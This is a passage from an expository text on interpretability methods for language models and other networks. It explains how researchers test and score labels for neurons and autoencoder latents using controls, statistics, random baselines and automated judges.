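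A latent could still match an attribute well because it responds to something that often appears with the attribute, such as a typical background. The researchers therefore generated pairs of images that differed in exactly one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, latents matched to "striped belly" should switch on and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off.

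Larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better but tended to do worse on the paired images, and medium sizes gave the best compromise. Large dictionaries match well partly because they contain more latents, some of which will fit a concept by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, a sensible precaution for anyone who searches thousands of latents for the best match to a concept.

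### Ruling out properties that go together

When nobody can generate such pairs, a researcher can compare existing examples that are alike in other respects. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, used this approach on a model trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model estimates the direction a particle came from. The researchers put each candidate latent through three tests in order, with separate data for finding candidates, validating them and testing their effects:

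1. Association: does the latent's activation separate events with the property from events without it?
2. Selectivity: does it still do so among events that are similar in other ways?
3. Causal relevance: does changing the latent change the model's output by more than changing comparable latents does?

Their best candidate fired on bright, cleanly recorded events and separated them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91. But bright events also differ from dim ones in other measurements, such as the number of light pulses, and the latent might have been responding to one of those. When the researchers matched events on five such variables, including pulse count, total charge and the particle's true direction, the AUROC fell to 0.79. Part of the original association came from these variables, but enough remained for the latent to pass.

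It then failed the third test. Setting it to zero changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, hardly more than the 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that fired about as often. Another latent became more active on average as the total charge rose, but it failed the selectivity test, so the researchers did not label it a brightness detector. Setting this second latent to zero increased the error on bright, clean events by 15 degrees.

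## What repeated trials show

Neuron D has passed its tests on a handful of sentences. The next premise is that it fires for Colorado across trials. In most sciences, a trial is one run of a measurement, and repeating it shows how much of the result was chance. But rerunning the same sentence through a trained network gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so a thousand reruns provide no more evidence than one.

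In this field, a trial uses one text, and a second trial needs a different one. Researchers can also repeat the whole search on another network or with another autoencoder.

### Repeats and variants in the human brain

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from neurons in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Each picture appeared for one second, six times, in random order. The researchers counted a neuron as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes (electrical pulses) across the six showings was at least two and exceeded the average before the pictures appeared by five standard deviations.

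One neuron in the hippocampus fired an average of 4.85 spikes in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, with a standard deviation of 3.59, so a single showing could easily produce almost none. Averaging six showings reduces the typical error to 3.59/√6, or about 1.5 spikes.

Showing one photograph six times can establish only that the neuron responds to that photograph. Quian Quiroga and colleagues varied the pictures to find out whether it responds to the person. They showed about 94 images in a morning session, and later showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had triggered a response. The Aniston neuron fired for all seven pictures that showed her alone, and very weakly or not at all for the 80 others. In another patient, a neuron fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

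The researchers also checked how often luck would produce such a result. For each responsive unit (a neuron, or a few that the electrode couldn't separate), they calculated the AUROC for pictures of the person against all other pictures. They then repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. A unit passed only if its AUROC for the person was higher than all 99 of the others. About one unit in a hundred should pass by luck, so one or two of the 132 responsive units might have passed, but 51 did.

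Eight of those 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that they found these preferences within about half an hour, using a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, which suggests that each neuron responds to other things as well. Neuron D may too, since it has been tested on only a few dozen sentences. Tests of D have an equivalent of the seven different pictures, but not of the six showings.

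### What to vary in a network

Each kind of variation counts against a different explanation of why the pattern fired:

| What varies | Explanation it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the sentence | The neuron responds to something else, such as snow | "My cousin votes in Colorado." |
| The wording | It responds to one phrase | "Colorado lawmakers", "the legislature in Colorado" |
| Spelling and language | It responds to particular tokens | "COLORADO", or the name in Japanese script |
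| The corpus | The label holds for only one kind of text | Court rulings, forum posts, computer code |
| The network's training seed | The neuron is an accident of one training run | The same design and data, but new starting weights |
| The autoencoder's seed | The latent is an accident of one dictionary | A second autoencoder for the same network |
| The model | The pattern is peculiar to one design or set of training data | A model from another company |

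Researchers can test a label by changing the text. They can also change the seed or the model to test whether training reliably produces the pattern, but a neuron that exists in only one network could still represent Colorado there.

A failed trial usually narrows the label rather than refuting it. If D fires for "Colorado" and "COLORADO" but not for the name in Japanese, "Colorado in Latin script" may still be right. The neuron's layer also matters. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, cites work that found language-specific neurons mainly in a model's first and last layers, so a neuron from an early layer may fail a translation test even if the model has a concept of Colorado that works in every language. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) found that most neurons in a middle layer contribute to patterns for many abstract ideas, topics and languages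 at once.

The rare latents that Huang and colleagues found to be fragile under paraphrase were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. In GPT-2, they typically survived paraphrase about 59% to 65% of the time. Latents active on at least half of all inputs survived more than 95% of the time. Rare latents survived about as often in Gemma 2 9B as in GPT-2, and much more often in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at least 93% of the time.

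These percentages need to be compared with how often a latent would survive if the researcher replaced the text with an unrelated one. That baseline is 50% for a latent that is active on half of all inputs, but at most 5% for a rare latent. Surviving 60% of paraphrases is therefore good evidence that a rare latent responds to something in the meaning or the shared words. But 60% is a poor result if the label is supposed to hold however someone phrases the idea.

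### How many texts are enough

Suppose D fires on 18 of 20 new texts about Colorado. Its sensitivity in the sample is 90%, but another 20 texts might give 75% or 100%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Researchers calculate it with a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For proportions, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

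Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96. For 18 out of 20 texts, the interval runs from 70% to 97%, and for 180 out of 200, it runs from 85% to 93%. Twenty texts are therefore enough to show that D usually fires for Colorado, but not to tell whether it misses about 3% of mentions or 30%.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent, and texts written for an experiment often aren't. Suppose the researcher wrote four sentences and made five small variations of each. If D fires on one variation, it will probably fire on the other four. A common correction replaces n with an effective number of texts:

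effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of texts in each group, and r is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 20 texts provide about as much information as 6.7 independent texts, and the interval widens to between 52% and 99%. If variations of a sentence always give the same result, the 20 texts provide only as much information as four. Twenty sentences by different writers are much stronger evidence than 20 fillings of one template.

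Even independent texts support conclusions only about the kind of text they came from, so an interval calculated from news stories does not apply to poems.

### Luck among 442,368 neurons

A researcher who finds D by searching a whole network has a further problem. Take a neuron that fires on a random 10% of texts, whatever they are about. The probability that it fires on five Colorado texts out of five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This looks like overwhelming evidence that a neuron with such a record isn't firing at random. But Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, and if all of them fired at random on 10% of texts, about four would have a perfect record:

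442,368 × 0.00001 ≈ 4.4

The result also depends heavily on how often a neuron normally fires. A neuron that fires on half of all texts has a 1 in 32 chance of firing on all five by chance. Any report of "five out of five" should include the neuron's firing rate on other texts and the number of neurons searched.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts the best-known warning about such searches in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported that parts of its brain responded, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions in its activations still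 correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes false discoveries of this kind. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 442,368 neurons, a 5% level becomes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A neuron that normally fires on 10% of texts does not pass by firing on five out of five, but it just passes by firing on seven out of seven, which has a probability of 10⁻⁷. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected neurons, so it suits searches for candidate neurons.

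The alternative is to confirm the candidates on texts not used in the search. Suppose the researcher takes every neuron that had a perfect record in the search, tests it on five new texts, and keeps it if it fires on at least four. A random neuron passes with a probability of 0.00046, so the chance that any of the four lucky ones passes is about 0.2%. A neuron that really fires on 90% of Colorado texts passes 92% of the time. Requiring five out of five would reject it 41% of the time.

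Confirmation works only if the researcher settles the label and the threshold before looking at the new texts. For example, Huang and colleagues tried several methods and settings for training an autoencoder so that its rare latents would survive paraphrasing more often. On the texts they used to choose among these, the best version raised survival by 12.3 percentage points. On 856 texts that had no role in the choice, the gain was 8.8 points, so the improvement was real but smaller than the first figure suggested.

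### Neurons that recur in other networks

A neuron that appears repeatedly when models are trained from different random starting weights is unlikely to be an accident. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in each of the others across 100 million tokens.

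With so many neurons to choose from, even a meaningless neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. The researchers therefore also found each neuron's best match after randomly rotating the other model's layers, which replaces every neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They subtracted the neuron's correlation with its best-matching mixture from its correlation with its best-matching real neuron, and called the difference the excess correlation. For example, a neuron whose best match is 0.80 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

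In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified as universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation. One fired almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical texts. The universal neurons also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally strongly active, as a neuron for a single concept should be.

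Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. Setting universal neurons to zero disrupted the models' predictions far more than setting other neurons to zero. The share depends on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal, and no principle favours one cutoff over another. At 300,000 steps, the share was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6.

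A neuron without a counterpart could still be meaningful, because another network might spread the same information over several neurons. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found evidence that much of the similarity between models is spread out in this way. They compared single entries of a layer's hidden state (for a transformer, the residual stream) across 12 models from six families. They paired each entry in one model with its closest match in another using some sentences, then measured the correlation on others. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell only to 0.25 after a random rotation, which replaces the entries with random mixtures of them. The original entries matched better than the mixtures in all 12 pairs of models, which suggests that individual entries have some significance of their own, but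 the difference was small.

Finding a close match for D in a second network would therefore strengthen the case that D is a feature, but not finding one would hardly weaken it. These figures come from small models, and gated neurons in newer models may recur more or less often.

### Autoencoders that disagree

Researchers can also vary the random seed of the autoencoder that produces the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used different random seeds to train two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then matched the latents one-to-one across the two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produced that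 pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents, the learned units that researchers try to label. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, the shared portion was 30%. Training more autoencoders turned up further matches only slowly. With nine of them for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight.

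Latents without a counterpart can still have labels that score well on an automated test. One such label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1. The algorithm could pair this latent only with one for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10, so a researcher with the other dictionary would not have found it.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that its autoencoders were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to that paper's smaller dictionaries and older design, which penalises active latents instead of keeping a fixed number active. In their own tests, older designs agreed more often across seeds and larger dictionaries less often. The Arabic-script latent, which had a match of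 0.91 in a second transformer, came from a small dictionary of the older design.

Some researchers think this instability matters less than it seems. Paulo and Belrose themselves suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activations, not necessarily the only one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison used only the decoder. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

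Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to account for the unstable latents' lower activity. The unstable latents' labels were more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for the stable group.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs tend to occupy the same region of activation space, even though their directions differ. For example, one dictionary could have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could have (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet weighted sums of either set can produce any vector in the same three-dimensional space.

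This is a good defence of the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who has labelled one latent. If another run would replace "country names in Supreme Court citations" with three latents that each cover part of it and part of something else, the label describes one way of dividing the space. Training a second autoencoder is a way to check for this, and it takes little compute compared with training the network itself.

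### Random networks and random directions

A pattern may be consistent and far above chance without reflecting anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such patterns as the harder cases because correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove them. Researchers can address this by running the same analysis on a system that can't have learned the concept.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. The researchers then gave a judge model each label, along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and had it classify whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the latent fired.

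The scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the labels can reflect single words rather than anything learned in training. A random network still gives each word the same embedding every time and processes it in a fixed way, so an autoencoder can find latents for single words. "The word 'Colorado'" would be a correct label for such a latent. Heap and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random networks but increased from layer to layer in trained ones, as latents came to cover more than one word.

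In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, the encoder was random, which largely fixed in advance what each latent would respond to. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions started out random and could change during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

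The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. When the researchers picked the single best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, the random versions scored 0.69, against 0.72 for normal autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

The directions in the soft-frozen version are not entirely random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training turn each one by up to 37 degrees. The stricter versions had worse label scores, and with a random encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that a label score of 0.87 is weak evidence that training found the right direction, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

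The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. On the more realistic version of this data, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those features were among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

A label for neuron D should therefore do better than several alternatives:

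- The luckiest of all the neurons in the search, which calls for a correction or for new texts.
- The best neuron that the same search finds in a copy of the network with random weights.
- The best of an equally large number of random directions in the trained network.
- A simple rule that looks for the word "Colorado".

Suppose D separates Colorado texts from others with an AUROC of 0.97, and the best neuron in the random copy reaches 0.95. D's high score is then weak evidence about what the network learned. Suppose the researcher then switches to texts that refer to Colorado without naming it. If D scores 0.94 and the random copy's best neuron drops to 0.60, the difference is hard to explain except as a result of training.

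### Companions that never leave the concept

Consistent responses, however many, cannot separate a concept from something that always accompanies it. The Aniston neuron responded to all seven photographs of Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to a picture, without Aniston, of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. The labels "Jennifer Aniston" and "the cast of *Friends*" predict the same response to every photograph of Aniston alone, so 700 more of them would not have favoured either label. The photograph of Kudrow favoured "the cast of *Friends*", because only that label predicts a response to it.

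Language models probably learn to link abstract ideas to the topics they usually appear with, because these links help predict text. *How Language Models Make Analogies* found that neurons for an idea also carried information about its usual topic.

For neuron D, the most obvious companion of the state is its name. If all the positive texts contain the word "Colorado", a neuron for the word and a neuron for the state will both fire on 20 out of 20. Both will do so again in a second corpus, and in a second network if they have counterparts there. Translating the texts into Spanish or French doesn't help, since the name stays the same. The two explanations come apart only when the researcher writes texts that have one property without the other:

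| Text | Word | State | If D tracks the word | If D tracks the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister teaches in Colorado. | Yes | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| Austin, Texas, lies on the Colorado River. | Yes | No | Fires | Silent |
| She teaches in the state whose capital is Denver. | No | Yes | Silent | Fires |
| Her sister teaches in Utah. | No | No | Silent | Silent |

(The river in the second sentence runs entirely within Texas and is not the one that begins in the state of Colorado.) A researcher can distinguish the two explanations with a few texts like those in the middle rows, but not with any number like those in the first and last rows. D might also fire on both kinds of middle-row text, in which case "Colorado, by name or description" would fit better than either label.

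Some properties always occur together in today's world. Every living species of bird has feathers and no other living animal does, so a neuron for birds and a neuron for feathered animals would fire on exactly the same living species. A researcher can try to tell the two apart by writing about an imaginary mammal with feathers, since a network can process text that isn't true.

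## Writing the label and scoring it

The search for neuron D began with a concept, Colorado, and looked for a unit that tracked it. Researchers who want to label a whole network have to work in the opposite direction, because nobody can list in advance every concept that hundreds of thousands of units might track. They pick a unit and ask what it responds to. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text, called a corpus, through the model and record the unit's activation on every token.
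2. Collect the excerpts with the highest activations, which researchers call top-activating examples.
3. Sample more excerpts from the rest of the unit's range, and some on which it doesn't fire.
4. Propose a wording that covers the excerpts on which the unit fires and excludes the others.

Many researchers skip the third step to save time, which makes it easy to choose the wrong wording.

### Three labels for the same excerpts

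Suppose an invented neuron has these top-activating examples, and fires on "Colorado" in each:

- She was born in Denver, Colorado, in 1962.
- The firm, based in Boulder, Colorado, makes skis.
- They met in Aspen, Colorado, during a storm.

The labels "Colorado", "US states" and "place names before a comma" each fit all three. The last label is possible even though the activation at "Colorado" can't depend on a later comma. A comma is very likely after a city and a state, and the neuron might help the model predict it.

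Ten more excerpts of the same form would fit all three labels equally well. To choose between them, the researcher needs texts on which they predict different results:

| New text | "Colorado" | "US states" | "Place names before a comma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado voted on Tuesday. | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| She was born in Provo, Utah, in 1962. | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| She was born in Lyon, France, in 1962. | Silent | Silent | Fires |

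The first two texts are enough to tell the labels apart, because each label predicts a different pair of results. If the neuron doesn't fire on the first text but does on the second, the third shows whether it responds to place names in general or only to US states before a comma.

Real excerpts can be just as ambiguous. One of the top examples for the east-coast neuron that Choi and colleagues found is a beer review that mentions Colorado brews just before east-coast ones. Another is a timestamp ending in "-0500", the offset for US Eastern Standard Time. Someone who saw only the beer review could propose several wrong labels.

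Weaker activations can also change the choice of label, as they did for the latent that responded to nuclear weapons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing the excerpts used to label more than 500 SAE latents. Labels based only on the excerpts that activated a latent most strongly were concise and rarely covered texts that did not activate it, but they missed many of its weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of the weaker ones and scored better on average, but some were too broad to be useful because the language model wrote them to fit every excerpt.

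### One neuron, three corpora

A more serious problem is that the top examples depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined individual units of a final-layer BERT vector that summarises a whole sentence. Among questions from Quora, the top examples for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date, and in novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear label, but the three labels were unrelated.

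Unit 221 was not unusual. The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of sets of top examples for single units, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Annotators saw patterns about as often in the top examples for random directions (82% of sets), so a clear theme among the top examples is weak evidence that a unit means anything.

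The researchers' main explanation is geometric. Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the unit under study is the first. Quora questions lie around (1, 5) and Wikipedia sentences around (1, −5). The questions with the highest first entry might be about songs, at (3, 5), while those sentences from Wikipedia might begin with dates, at (3, −5). Both groups have an activation of 3, but they are far apart. Sentences that lie close together tend to resemble each other, so the highest-scoring sentences in each corpus seem to share a theme even if the direction has no single meaning. Annotators also see patterns that aren't there, which adds to the problem. The most generous of the six found almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

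To avoid the illusion, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora and keeping only the labels that hold in all of them. Their data suggest that some labels would survive. They checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

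These units are entries of a sentence vector rather than neurons inside an MLP, and BERT is an old model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But newer studies also find that the corpus matters. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on a 10-million-token sample of web text, so a researcher using that sample would have had no excerpts for them. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

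testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post from November, argues that using more ordinary text doesn't solve the problem. The post responds to Goodfire's finding that short descriptions fit most neurons. Much of the reason for interpreting models is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a description should also hold on unfamiliar text. The post suggests testing descriptions on random word sequences, on prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also proposes asking whether a description helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

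The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that any particular description would fail. It is right, though, that the percentage of neurons judged "interpretable" depends on the texts as well as the neurons, and could be much lower on untested texts.

### How one model labels another

Nobody has time to read excerpts for every unit of a large model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI handed the work to GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. Their method has three steps:

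1. An explainer model reads a few top-activating examples, with the activation of each token, and writes a short label.
2. A simulator model reads the label and some other excerpts, without the activations, and predicts the activation of each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program compares the predictions with the true activations. The score is the correlation between them.

For example, a neuron's label might be "Colorado", and the simulator might make these predictions:

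| Token | She | left | Colorado | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The correlation between true activations a and predictions p is:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The true activations have a mean ā of 2.5 and the predictions have a mean p̄ of 2.75. The numerator is 34.5 and the two sums under the root are 43 and 28.75, so r = 34.5 / √(43 × 28.75) ≈ 0.98. The score would be the same if every prediction were half as large, because correlation does not depend on scale.

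A simulator with the label "US states" could make the same predictions for this sentence and also score 0.98. The two labels lead to different predictions only on other texts. Suppose the researcher adds "She left Utah yesterday", on which the neuron doesn't fire. A simulator with the label "Colorado" predicts zeros for the new sentence, and its score over all eight tokens stays at 0.98. With the label "US states", the simulator predicts 0, 1, 7 and 3 again, and its score drops to 0.61.

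Bills and colleagues scored labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the average score was only 0.15. In its summary of the work, OpenAI says that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its label after it was given the neuron's activations on them.

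The following year, Choi and colleagues labelled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each. They had the explainer write 25 candidate labels and kept the one with the highest score. Having several candidates helped, for example, with a neuron in the last layer whose top examples included text in English, Russian and Italian. A label about stability and reliability scored 0.08, one about technical information scored 0.01, and one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The first label was evidently based on the meaning of words like "stable", but the neuron was responding to their spelling.

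Choosing the best of many candidate labels can favor one that scored well by chance, but the effect was small here. When the researchers rescored 100 labels on new excerpts, the scores changed by 0.04 on average. The choice of simulator mattered much more. The same labels for the same neurons averaged 0.61 with a simulator trained for this task and 0.38 with an ordinary language model. A correlation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

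The excerpts for these scores were 20 top examples and 5 random texts. As with "US states", a label can therefore score well without fitting the neuron's weaker activations or excluding similar concepts.

### Detection, fuzzing and easy negatives

Simulating every token is slow. Paulo and colleagues developed cheaper tests in which a language model acts as a judge and only has to answer yes or no. These have become standard for SAE latents, partly because the researchers released their software, Delphi. The two most common are:

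- Detection: the judge reads the label and several excerpts, and decides which of them activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires.

A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. For a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" helps the judge identify the right token but not the right sentences. The researchers also asked people to rate how well labels fitted excerpts. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

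The score also depends on what share of the excerpts activate the latent. An early version of the detection test, described in a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, used 50 activating excerpts and 20 non-activating ones, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of excerpt and gives such a judge 50%.

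Balancing doesn't help if the negative examples are too easy, like the recipes in the search for neuron D. If a latent fires only for Colorado and its label is "US states", the label scores 100% when the negative examples are recipes, but only 50% when they are texts about Utah, Ohio and other states, because the judge wrongly marks all of those texts as matches.

Most tests draw their negatives at random from the corpus, so the negatives are more like the recipes. If one excerpt in a hundred mentions another state, then about 82% of the time a set of 20 random negatives will contain no such mention, and the test will miss the error. EleutherAI acknowledges that random negatives are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. The group also tried harder negatives, taken from texts that activate latents with similar directions. These are promising because feature splitting often gives neighbouring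 latents closely related meanings.

### Telling a bad label from a bad pattern

A low score can mean that the label is wrong, or that the pattern has no single theme for any label to capture. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to distinguish these cases with four measures:

| Measure | What the researchers do | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare activations on these with activations on random texts | The wording is too vague or wrong |
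| Responsiveness | A language model rates real texts for the concept, and the researchers check whether texts with the concept have higher activations | The pattern doesn't track the concept |
| Purity | From the same ratings, they check whether the highest activations are all on texts with the concept | The pattern also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | They change the pattern's activation and check whether the concept appears more often in the output | The pattern has little effect on the concept in the output |

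Clarity and responsiveness both use the AUROC, rescaled so that chance gives 0:

score = |2 × AUROC − 1|

Purity is the average precision. To calculate it, the researcher sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation and goes down the list. At each text that contains the concept, the researcher records the share of texts up to and including that one that contain it, then averages these shares at the end.

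An invented example shows why the last two differ. A neuron labelled "Colorado" also responds to HTTP requests. Of 102 texts, two are about Colorado, two contain HTTP requests and 98 contain neither. The four texts with the highest activations are, in order, HTTP, Colorado, HTTP and Colorado, and the neuron does not activate on the rest. The AUROC is 0.985 because the Colorado texts have higher activations than nearly all the others, so responsiveness is 0.97. Purity is only (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5. Clarity would be close to 1, because a model given the label will write about Colorado, not HTTP requests.

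A label can also score high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity. Puri and colleagues describe a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt". In real text, the label was close enough for the two high scores. But a model given only "belt" will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the latent, so clarity was low. Many SAE latents had this combination of scores, which suggests that their labels were roughly right but not precise enough.

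Puri and colleagues also tested a sample of the neuron labels that Choi and colleagues had published. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% of the sample by simulation score was only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and was worse on purity, so choosing labels by simulation score did not filter out neurons that respond to several things.

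Researchers can also test a pattern without a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a person or a language model five excerpts, four of which activate a latent, and ask them to find the intruder that doesn't. Someone who can do this reliably has understood what the other four have in common, even if they couldn't put it into words.

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from a small language model and averaged 64%, or 78% on excerpts from the top tenth of each latent's range. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, which supports using a language model as the judge for larger samples.

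Intruder scores help explain why a label does badly at detection. If people can find the intruder, the pattern has a theme and needs a better label. If they can't, rewording the label is unlikely to help.

### Agents that revise their labels

The most useful step in labeling a feature is trying to prove the label wrong, and a single attempt at a label leaves this out. Several recent systems use AI agents that run experiments on a model and revise the label based on the results. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not, records the activations, and rewrites the label to account for the failures. One latent was first labeled as expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, but after testing, the agent found that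 the latent responded mainly to informal French. For another, labels about computer code and about medical research did about equally well, so the agent reported that the latent was polysemantic.

One of the revised labels ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because the agent made up to four revisions. If it ranked the original and four equally good revisions at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that testing helps, because the revision corrected an identifiable mistake.

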